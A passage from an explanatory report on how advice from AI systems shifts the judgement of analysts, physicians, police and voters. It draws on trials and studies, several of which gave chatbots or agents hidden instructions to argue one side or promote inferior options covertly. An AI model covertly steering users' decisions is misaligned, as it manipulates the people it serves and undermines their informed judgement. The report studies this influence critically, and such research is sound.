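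This analysis was exploratory. Four leans can combine in 16 ways, which leaves about three analysts per combination, so a repeat of the trial could easily give a different figure. Cornelißen notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan beforehand stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result after they have seen the data. A flip rate of 72 points is too large for such choices to explain, but results close to the borderline deserve more caution.

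The trial comes closest to testing replacement in one registered result, which measured whether the agent's final lean made analysts recommend something that contradicted their own estimate. The effect was 23 points in that direction, with p = 0.110. This evidence is too weak to establish the effect, but if it is real, some analysts abandoned their own finding because the agent disagreed, which is much more serious than choosing one sound method over another. The rest of the trial couldn't test replacement, because both options were always defensible and the researchers planted no errors in the agent's work for analysts to catch.

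### Why the analysts followed

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they simply went along with it. The difference matters for deciding whether the agent took over the decisions, because someone who weighs an argument and accepts it has still used their own judgement.

The best evidence for persuasion is that so many analysts gave up a preference they had already stated. They also repeated the agent's arguments afterwards, but this is weaker evidence, because an analyst who accepted an option to save time and later had to justify it would naturally use the arguments in the chat.

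Many analysts may not have minded which option they used. If two methods are about equally good, taking the agent's suggestion is a reasonable way to break the tie. According to Cornelißen, the agent spoke first on 77% of the choices, and on 39% of them the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In those cases there may have been no judgement for the agent to change. That makes the 86% less worrying as a sign of how easily experts give up their opinions. The board still has reason to worry, because a choice the analyst regarded as a tie could decide what happened to the service.

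Indifference is a weaker explanation for the analysts who stated a preference and then dropped it, unless that preference was very slight. It also poorly explains the results of the experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which hidden instructions made an adviser promote inferior options. The researchers had designed one of the four options in each case to be the best, yet Nonalgorithmic reports that the biased advisers shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points on purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and by up to 20 on emotional problems, such as a fight with a friend. Participants may not have been able to tell which option was best, though, and choosing a fitness tracker is quite different from choosing a statistical method.

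The other obvious reason to accept the agent's choice is that it saves effort. An analyst who disagrees has to explain the objection, and perhaps wait for new code and check it. The agent's suggestion may also have anchored analysts, especially those who had no view of their own when they read it.

A further trial could separate these explanations. If the agent named an option without giving reasons, persuasion should mostly disappear, while analysts who wanted to break a tie or save time would follow the suggestion about as often as before. If the agent had working code ready for both options, following its suggestion would no longer save time. Asking analysts beforehand how strongly they preferred each option would show which of them were indifferent. Each explanation probably applies to some analysts, but the existing results don't show how much of the 72 points each accounts for.

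### What people notice and what they report

After the task, the analysts explained in a questionnaire, without access to the chat, why they had chosen each option over the alternative. Of the 50 analysts, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

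They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they hadn't forgotten what they did. No one suspected that the researchers had assigned the agent's views. The analysts also rated their confidence in the recommendation, from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on it). Those who followed the agent on all four choices averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73. A board could not have used the analysts' confidence to judge how independent their advice was.

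The questionnaire asked for reasons, and people seldom say where they got a reason, so the answers don't show that the analysts concealed the agent's role or were unaware of it. An analyst who had learned the same argument from a textbook would probably not have mentioned the textbook. The 77% also needs a comparison, because there are only so many good arguments for measuring yield per hectare, and analysts who chose it without any help would have used some of them too. The nearly verbatim answers are harder to explain this way.

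新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind describing the result as classic subliminal manipulation. "Subliminal" seems the wrong word, because the agent argued in plain text and the analysts were free to respond. They couldn't see the instruction behind its arguments, but an analyst working with an ordinary agent can't see where its preferences come from either.

People misjudge what influences them even without AI, and experience doesn't seem to prevent this. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the listing prices of properties and asked estate agents and undergraduates to value them. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listing price influenced them as heavily as the undergraduates. The undergraduates admitted this, but the estate agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their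 own professional judgement.

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes from the trial with analysts that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues showed that people's ratings of the adviser are no better a guide. In the emotional problems, 87.2% of participants called the neutral adviser helpful, and 86.5% called one of the two biased advisers helpful. The ratings distinguished the advisers slightly more clearly in the financial decisions, where 97.5% called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% and 78.9% for the biased ones.

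Records of what people type have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an automated analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to attribute decisions to users or to Claude. It attributed about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and which approach to take) to users, and about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan to Claude. This division of labour appears to leave people in control of what matters.

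The two studies don't necessarily conflict. More than half of those sessions involved writing, fixing or testing code. Users often arrived with their own goal, while the analysts were given a task by a stranger. But a transcript shows only who stated a decision, not whether the idea came from the agent.

### Expertise, checking and errors

Working without the agent also had drawbacks. Of the 61 analysts recruited, 11 chose to work without AI. Reviewers who didn't know which analysts had used the agent found serious flaws in the methods or code of 6 of those 11, compared with 3 of the 50 who had used it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

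A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the agent prevented the errors, because the 11 analysts weren't a random group. People who prefer to work without AI may differ in other ways, including how recently they have practised this sort of analysis. Still, a board would probably prefer a sound analysis that follows an agent's preferences to an invalid one that is entirely the analyst's own.

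Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how much the agent influenced the analysts, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial. A trial with 50 people can detect only large differences between subgroups, so it could have missed a modest benefit of experience. The analysts were also new to farming, and someone with ten years' experience measuring crop yields might have held a firmer view about hectares and operating costs.

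In the think-aloud study by Ma and colleagues, by contrast, expertise seemed to matter, since experts checked the agent's work more. These results are consistent if checking mainly catches errors. An expert who reads every line of code can find a wrong formula, but will find no error in code that measures yield per hectare correctly. Cornelißen makes the same point about software teams, who review code for mistakes and so overlook defensible choices that nobody on the team really made. Expertise also varied less in the larger trial, where everyone had passed a test, whereas Ma and colleagues chose people with varying skill in data science.

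In the think-aloud study, people who delegated more were likelier to hand in invalid work. This is compatible with the finding that analysts with an agent made fewer serious errors, because everyone in the think-aloud study used the agent, and it compares only people who delegated more with people who delegated less. Those who delegated most may have done so because they found the task hard. An agent could also prevent many errors overall and still leave some in the work of the people least able to spot them. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents should be judged partly by whether their users can still evaluate the work.

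### Making the choices visible

Herdağdelen and colleagues write that the agent's influence in the trial came from "making the case for only one option". It seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. They propose that agents either give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view before offering their own.

The trial gives tentative support to the second proposal. Analysts who had already stated a preference kept it 40% of the time when the agent disagreed, whereas analysts overall went against the agent on only 14% of choices. But people who volunteer a preference probably hold it more firmly than people who are asked for one. Barron and Fries also found that asking investors for an estimate first brought them no closer to the truth, so the gain from asking every analyst could be small.

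Giving the best argument for each option addresses what went wrong more directly, although nobody in the trial received such advice. An indifferent analyst would still have to choose, and might take whichever option the agent listed first. Turner suggests a standing instruction telling the agent to point out each choice and explain why the analyst might decide differently. Turner also wants to know, before signing an analysis, how its conclusions would change under the alternatives.

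That would be fairly easy to find out for the farming cooperative. Four choices with two options each give 16 analyses, and an agent could run them all in little more time than it takes to run one. If the service cleared the board's threshold in, say, every analysis that used yield per hectare and in none that used operating costs, the analyst could report that. The board would then have to say what it meant by productivity, which was its decision from the start.

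## Decisions in medicine, courts and policing

The analysts in the coin-flip trial chose between two sound methods, and the farming cooperative they advised didn't exist. A doctor who follows bad advice can harm a patient, and a police officer who signs a bad report can help convict the wrong person. Researchers have run experiments on both kinds of work, though many more on doctors.

### Following advice and moving towards it

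Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors can treat the low pressure with fluid through a vein, vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels), or both. The right amounts are often unclear, especially if the patient also has a weak heart. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six difficult cases adapted from real patients' records. For each case, the physicians chose a treatment for the next four hours.

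An AI system advised each physician on all but one case, which the researchers picked at random. The answers to those cases show what physicians do unaided. The system found the 100 most similar moments in other patients' records and favoured the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. It was not a language model, and its advice therefore contained a conclusion but no narrative.

Most of the treatments fit on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. If the system recommends up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor, Sivaraman and colleagues sort the physician's choice as follows.

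| | No vasopressor | One vasopressor | Several vasopressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diuretics (to remove fluid) | Other | Other | Other |
| No fluid | Other | Adjacent | Other |
| Up to 1 litre | Adjacent | Recommended | Adjacent |
| More than 1 litre | Other | Adjacent | Other |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation from the system chose that treatment in 26.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw no recommendation chose the same treatment in 8.0%. By this measure, the advice changed about 19 decisions in 100, though physicians who saw it did not follow it in nearly three-quarters of their decisions.

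The share of adjacent choices was 33% both with and without the recommendation, but this average combines two opposite changes, which appear when the cases are separated by whether following the advice would have helped.

| Adjacent choices | Unaided | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Poor advice | 25.5% | 38.8% |

Taken alone, the rise under poor advice could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes is too large to be. A panel of five sepsis experts had also rated every option beforehand, and by their ratings, adjacent treatments were far more likely than more distant ones to be the best choice when the advice was poor.

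Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians adapted weak advice into better plans, probably because surprising recommendations made them reconsider their cases. One physician wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

A simpler process, in which every physician moves one square towards the advice whether it is good or bad, could produce much the same table. When the advice was good, nearly half would have chosen an adjacent square without it, so one step would take them onto the recommendation. Most of those given poor advice would have started further away, so one step would bring them next to it. This process should therefore have put more physicians on the recommended treatment when the advice was good. The researchers found no reliable difference, but with only six cases they could easily have missed one. Under either explanation, the advice moved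 many physicians part of the way, which a study that recorded only whether they followed it would have missed.

Moving partway toward the recommendation did not make the physicians' decisions worse. Physicians with a recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have done so only 31.8% of the time. This is strong evidence that advice can influence a professional decision without replacing the professional's judgement.

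Other physicians saw two or three options to consider, or up to three to avoid. The researchers had expected these formats to encourage more independent thought, but physicians did no better with them than with no advice. Those shown options to consider picked a listed treatment 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% unaided, and didn't seem to choose any better when the list was good. When the system wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. After the trial with analysts, the researchers proposed that agents argue for each option instead of just one. The sepsis results suggest that showing people more options doesn't necessarily make them think more, although a list of treatments differs from an argument for each.

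### Advice that reaches the doctor through the patient

A text can also influence a physician who has not read it. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) studied this at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. The hospital offered a language-model medical chatbot to some patients after they booked an appointment online.

The researchers randomly assigned 117 of the hospital's 179 physicians to an exposed group and the other 62 to an unexposed group. They then gave patients access to the chatbot in a random half of the appointments with exposed physicians. Comparing patients of the same physicians with and without access shows how the chatbot affected those who had it. Comparing patients without access across the two groups of physicians shows whether the effect spread to them, for instance because a physician who kept meeting chatbot users began to treat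 everyone differently.

The chatbot included a caution 87.6% of the time when it discussed antibiotics and 90.8% of the time when it discussed traditional Chinese medicine. But when it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time. It also usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned medication in 11.4% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned it in 58.9% of its replies.

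Six widely used models, given the same opening messages, all recommended tests much more freely than drugs. Chen and colleagues, who ran the comparison, attribute this to developers' fear of liability, since a drug that harms someone could lead to a lawsuit but an unnecessary test probably won't. The share of drug mentions in which a model recommended the drug without a caution ranged from 10% to 56%, which suggests that developers' choices matter. But some of the asymmetry is sensible, because a careful doctor with only a typed description of the symptoms would also suggest tests before drugs.

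Treatment moved in the same direction as the advice. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. The total cost of care did not change reliably.

These are averages over everyone who was offered the chatbot, but patients used it before only 17.1% of visits. If the offer made no difference to the other visits, the effect among users was about 27 points on prescriptions (4.6 ÷ 0.171) and 16 points on tests. That is a large effect for a text the prescriber never saw. It also illustrates the mixture problem, because a small average shift came from a big change in a minority of visits.

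It is less certain how patients influenced what physicians prescribed. The effects were concentrated among physicians who said in a survey that they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, and were largely absent among those who thought patients should strictly follow their doctor. This suggests that patients asked for tests or objected to drugs and that receptive physicians agreed. Some physicians may instead have ordered tests to protect themselves against patients who seemed likely to complain, but then the authoritarian physicians would probably have done so too.

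Chen and colleagues found no spillover to patients without the chatbot, who received similar treatment whether or not their physician was also seeing patients who had it. The gap between the two groups of physicians closed as soon as the experiment ended. However, only about one in twelve online appointments with an exposed physician involved a patient who had used the chatbot. Physicians might well change their habits if half of their consultations involved such patients.

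It is hard to say whether the patients were better off. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, and patients with access were slightly less likely to return within two weeks. But the researchers can't rule out that some patients went without a drug they needed.

### Physicians with correct and incorrect advice

The sepsis system made its own mistakes, but researchers can also insert mistakes deliberately to measure exactly what they do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A random half received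 error-free recommendations, and the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% for physicians who received error-free advice and 73.3% for those who received the partly wrong advice. The physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

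Those averages understate the effect of an error, because both groups had correct advice in half of the cases. If they did equally well on that half, the physicians with planted errors got the first diagnosis right in about 62% of the other half, since (90.5 + 61.7) ÷ 2 = 76.1. A wrong recommendation would then have lowered accuracy by almost 29 points, though physicians would still have reached the right diagnosis in most of those cases. The trial had no unaided group, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better without advice.

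Physicians can reach the same diagnosis as an AI without following its advice, and Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions during every consultation but displayed them in only about half, chosen at random. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if it was displayed and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden.

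More than two-thirds of the apparent deference would therefore have happened anyway, because hard cases mislead both doctors and models. The remaining 17 points could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The puzzle experiments on "cognitive surrender" had the same difficulty, but their baseline had to be guessed. Overall, the assistant seemed to help. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. However, the doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

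Physicians can abandon correct answers after seeing a language model's answer, even when it cites medical literature they could check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then revised their answers after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

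When physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the model's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The physicians judged for themselves whether the sources were supportive, rather than being randomly assigned supportive or unsupportive ones, and those who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The sources may therefore have caused only some of the wrong revisions.

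Explanations also had mixed effects. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, with the model's errors left in. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. A bare diagnosis added 5.0 points and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

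This result looks more favourable to explanations than that of the experiment on students' results and workers' incomes, where explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions without improving accuracy. One reason may be that radiologists know enough to find the faulty step. Another is that GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the bare diagnosis), so the radiologists who saw its reasoning had better advice. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this, but not when the researchers kept only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong.

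The ranked list did worst when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists gave GPT-4's top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of those cases, compared with 25% to 31% with the other two formats. As in the sepsis experiment, offering people several options did not make them more independent.

Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These drops are much larger than those in the trials with language models. The first ten suggestions were always right, which probably taught the readers to rely on them, and each suggestion gave only a category, with no reasoning to question.

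A warning about the particular case may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians. The signal could warn physicians only about errors that the three models noticed.

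Ignoring a language model can harm physicians' decisions as much as trusting it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% with a model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a later trial found that physicians improved whether they saw the model's opinion first or second.

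All of these physicians were working on test cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, and more than 9,000 real patients. A language model processed the officer's notes during the visit and raised a red alert if it detected a serious problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

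Partial adherence was also the most common response in real clinics, although nobody knows what the officers would have done without the alert. The experts thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Since the advice was good, this suggests that the officers often followed too little of it. Officers with the model wrote better notes and treatment plans, but their patients' treatment was not reliably less likely to fail within 14 days.

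### Police reports drafted from a recording

In criminal cases, the people who read a police report often did not witness the incident. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, explains that the report is frequently the only official record. It affects whether a court finds probable cause, whether a suspect stays in custody before trial, which evidence the court excludes, what plea bargain the prosecutor offers and how both sides prepare for trial.

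Some American police officers now write reports by editing a language model's draft. The COPS Office, part of the US Department of Justice, describes how this works with products such as Axon's Draft One. The officer uploads body-camera footage, the software transcribes the audio, and a model turns the transcript into a report. The officer then corrects the report, adds what is missing and submits it. Because the software can't interpret the video, officers are advised to narrate events aloud as they happen.

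If an officer shouts "Stop resisting" at a man who is silently backing away with his hands up, the transcript will include the order but not what the man did, and the draft report may say that he resisted. The officer saw what happened and can correct the draft, but a prosecutor who reads the report a week later would need to watch the footage to catch the error.

*No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial of Draft One, found no gain in writing speed, although vendors promise that drafts save time. The trial measured how long reports took to write, so it doesn't show whether the drafts changed what officers reported.

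In a follow-up, the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues tested whether police supervisors notice a difference between reports written with and without AI. They asked 92 supervisors, who had been approving reports for 22 years on average, to rate 80 reports from a randomised trial. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, 20 of the reports had started as AI drafts. The supervisors did no better than a coin flip at identifying them. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile, but approved both kinds equally often, about 22% of the time.

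The ACLU takes this as a sign that experienced managers aren't fooled by fluent prose. That seems too generous, since their doubts didn't change what they approved. The lower accuracy rating is also fairly weak evidence. The researchers tested six qualities, and even if AI affected none of them, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one result would look this reliable. Overall quality didn't differ between the two kinds of report.

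An error that survives review can alter what later readers remember. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report of the same incident, which was either accurate or contained false details. The false details made their memory worse and changed their view of the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Actively looking for errors reduced the damage, and so did watching body camera footage, although the researchers call the protection "partial" in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*

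Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a juror's position, but jurors wouldn't normally have read an accurate account first. Without one to compare the report with, they should be easier to mislead. The experiment also didn't test false details in a report by a human officer, so the effect may have nothing to do with AI. Jurors often hear the officer testify instead of reading the report, but an officer who prepares by rereading a flawed draft could misremember events in the same way and repeat the error in testimony.

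The evidence on prosecutors consists of policies and examples, not experiments. Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025) reports that prosecutors in King County, Washington, told local police not to draft reports with AI. They cited an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who hadn't been at the scene. Such a mistake is easy to prove, but it would be much harder to show that a draft had made a hesitant witness sound certain.

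Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that vendors could also have an incentive to train their models to leave out the use of their own equipment or describe it favourably. This would be difficult to detect, because each report could be true and the bias would show only across many of them.

### Draft rulings

At a later stage of a case, a judge or clerk may give a model the parties' arguments and the earlier decisions, ask it to draft a judgment with reasons, then edit and sign the result. The draft includes only some of the facts and treats certain precedents as decisive, so it can favour an outcome well before it states one.

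*Judge AI* (2026) uses GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which American federal judges decided an appeal based on a real war crimes case. The judges were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was, while law students who took the same test were more likely to follow precedent. GPT-4o behaved more like the students, so a ruling it drafted might also lean toward precedent. A judge who started from that draft would probably have to add the sympathetic considerations, which they might otherwise have weighed from the beginning.

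*Judge AI* doesn't show whether a model's draft would change a judge's ruling, because its models decided the case alone and no judge worked from their text. Researchers could measure the influence by giving judges the same file and randomly assigning them a draft for one side, a draft for the other, or no draft, as the trial with analysts randomised the agent's lean. The result is hard to predict. Judges are used to reading persuasive documents from both sides, but they know who wrote those documents and why.

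### Checking, feedback and responsibility

Text of the same quality can be fairly safe in one job and dangerous in another, depending on what the reader can compare it with.

| Who decides | Access to the raw evidence | Is the right answer ever learned? | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician using a model | Can examine the patient again | Sometimes, from tests or the patient's recovery | The physician |
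| Physician whose patient used a chatbot | Sees the patient, but not the chatbot's text | Sometimes | The physician, though the developer shaped the advice |
| Officer correcting a draft | Was at the scene and has the footage | Rarely, unless someone checks the footage | The officer who signs |
| Prosecutor | Has the file, and the footage if there is time to watch it | Rarely | The prosecutor, for the charge |
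| Judge or juror | Sees what the parties present | Rarely, since an appeal mostly tests the reasoning | The judge, for a ruling; no individual juror, for a verdict |

Access to the evidence probably matters most. The sepsis physicians could depart from a poor recommendation because they could see the patient's blood pressure and history. A prosecutor with only the report has to rely on it, like a manager with only the summary.

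Feedback may have helped people reject wrong answers in the puzzle experiments, but it is poor in every row of the table. A physician may find out within days that a diagnosis was wrong, but not how the patient would have done on another treatment. A guilty plea ends most inquiry into whether the police report was right, and the officer may then take the plea as confirmation that it was.

Whoever signs a report is responsible for its errors, which makes sense only if that person could have caught them, as a police officer usually could. The supervisor, the prosecutor and the judge depend on the officer having done so, and the finished report doesn't show them which sentences the officer wrote and which came from the model. A police department could let them check by keeping the model's first draft with the signed report.

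## Repeated exposure over weeks and across many users

Most people in the experiments so far used an AI system once, for an hour or two at most. A hiring manager may read summaries from the same software every working day. If the summaries keep attributing short jobs to ambition, the manager may come to see short jobs that way even without a summary. To detect this, a researcher would have to track the score the manager gives each record before reading its summary.

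### How small shifts could add up

Suppose the manager's unaided score for a record with two short jobs starts at 5, while the software's summaries of such records suggest an 8. Each summary closes 5% of whatever gap remains. The first moves the manager by 0.15 points, the next by 5% of the remaining 2.85 points, and so on. After n summaries,

share of the gap closed = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

After 14 summaries the share is 51%, so the manager's score is about 6.5. The score passes the interview threshold of 6 at the eighth summary, although no single summary moves it by more than 0.15 points.

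But people also forget what they read, talk to colleagues and meet candidates, and all of this may pull them back. Suppose that in each period the manager reads one summary, which closes 5% of the gap, and also returns 20% of the way to the starting point. The shift stops growing when the two movements are equal:

0.05 × (gap − shift) = 0.20 × shift, so shift = (0.05 ÷ 0.25) × gap.

That is a fifth of the gap. The manager levels off at 5.6 and never reaches 6, however many summaries they read.

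| Summaries read | Gap closed, no return | Gap closed, 20% return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 14% |
| 8 | 34% | 18% |
| 14 | 51% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% |

A short experiment can't tell these cases apart, because the first few exposures have nearly the same effect in both. It would help to measure weekly for several months, or to stop the summaries and keep measuring. After the summaries stop, the manager would stay at 6.5 if there is no return, but about half of the shift would disappear within three periods if the return is 20%. Researchers could also vary the spacing. If nothing fades, 14 summaries in a day should have the same effect as 14 over three months, whereas with fading they should have a larger immediate effect.

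### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot platform, had American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For one group, hidden instructions told the chatbot to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only after the conversation had touched on something like jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

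Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether the government should pay every adult $1,500 a month, this was equivalent to 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the covert argument may have had no effect on that question.

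Participants in the covert group rarely encountered the chatbot's argument. The researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week, and after five weeks added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. The average participant had 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued the assigned side, and more than half had none. When it raised the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The experiment therefore mostly compared one passing remark with one sustained argument, so it is a weak test of repetition.

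Rarity doesn't explain the whole difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert argument moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for those with the fewest openings, but the effect was no larger in the group with more. However, if the effects added up, each extra conversation would add about 0.03 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 1.2), a shift the experiment could barely detect even with all its participants.

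The two effects also differ in timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by then. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted.

A pilot on the same platform suggests that such effects fade. For about a week in July, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot. Hidden instructions made it argue to some users that social media is good for mental health, and give others a balanced account. The groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations that week, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks. The difference would have fallen this much over the first three weeks if it shrank by 16% a week, and over all nine if it shrank by 19% a week. These rates are rough, because each estimate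 has a wide margin of error and the difference didn't fall smoothly in the surveys in between. If the effect of the open conversation faded by 20% a week, it would shrink from 0.36 to 0.06 in eight weeks, less than twice the covert effect. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations designed to reduce people's confidence in their political views still had an effect up to 21 days later. This is consistent with fading by 20% a week, which would leave about half the effect after three weeks.

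The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that made the argument more often or more forcefully would probably lose more users.

These are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot can quietly change many political opinions with passing remarks, but they don't apply well to recruiting software. The subject comes up whenever a candidate has held short jobs, so every summary of such a candidate can repeat the same bias, and the manager reads it just before judging that candidate.

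### When people learn an AI's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested much more frequent exposure, though with image-processing systems and simple algorithms rather than language models. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. One group answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and an algorithm trained on that group's answers did so 65% of the time.

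The algorithm exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were unreliable. When answers contain little information about the faces, an algorithm can match more of them by favouring the more common answer. An algorithm trained on accurate labels with the same small bias did not exaggerate it, while one trained on random labels with that bias answered "more sad" every time. A hiring tool that learned from erratic past decisions might exaggerate a slight preference in the same way.

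Fifty new participants then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the algorithm's and could then change their own. Their initial answers matter most because they gave them before seeing the algorithm's answer for that set. In the first 50 trials, 50.7% of initial answers were "more sad". In the last 50, the share was 61.4%, about three-quarters of the way from the participants' starting rate to the algorithm's. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase. This was partly because those answers were less biased, but beliefs about the source mattered too. When the researchers told participants that the algorithm was another person, the share reached only 55.3%.

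Unaided judgement can therefore move towards an AI's with repetition, as the accumulation model assumes. Glickman and Sharot didn't test participants again later, so how long the change lasts is unknown. A guess about faces seen for half a second is also probably easier to shift than a recruiter's opinion of short jobs. The feedback loop ran only once, from people to an algorithm and back to people. Nobody retrained the algorithm on the second group's more biased answers, so we don't know whether another round would have added as much bias.

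Repetition can also improve people's judgement. In another task, participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An accurate algorithm made their estimates increasingly accurate, and a biased one made them more biased by a similar amount. But participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

### When constant advice loses its effect

Some people become less receptive as the advice continues. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. An AI adviser recommended a good option to some participants every time, but gave the others no advice on two of the decisions. Participants did not find out whether any answer was right.

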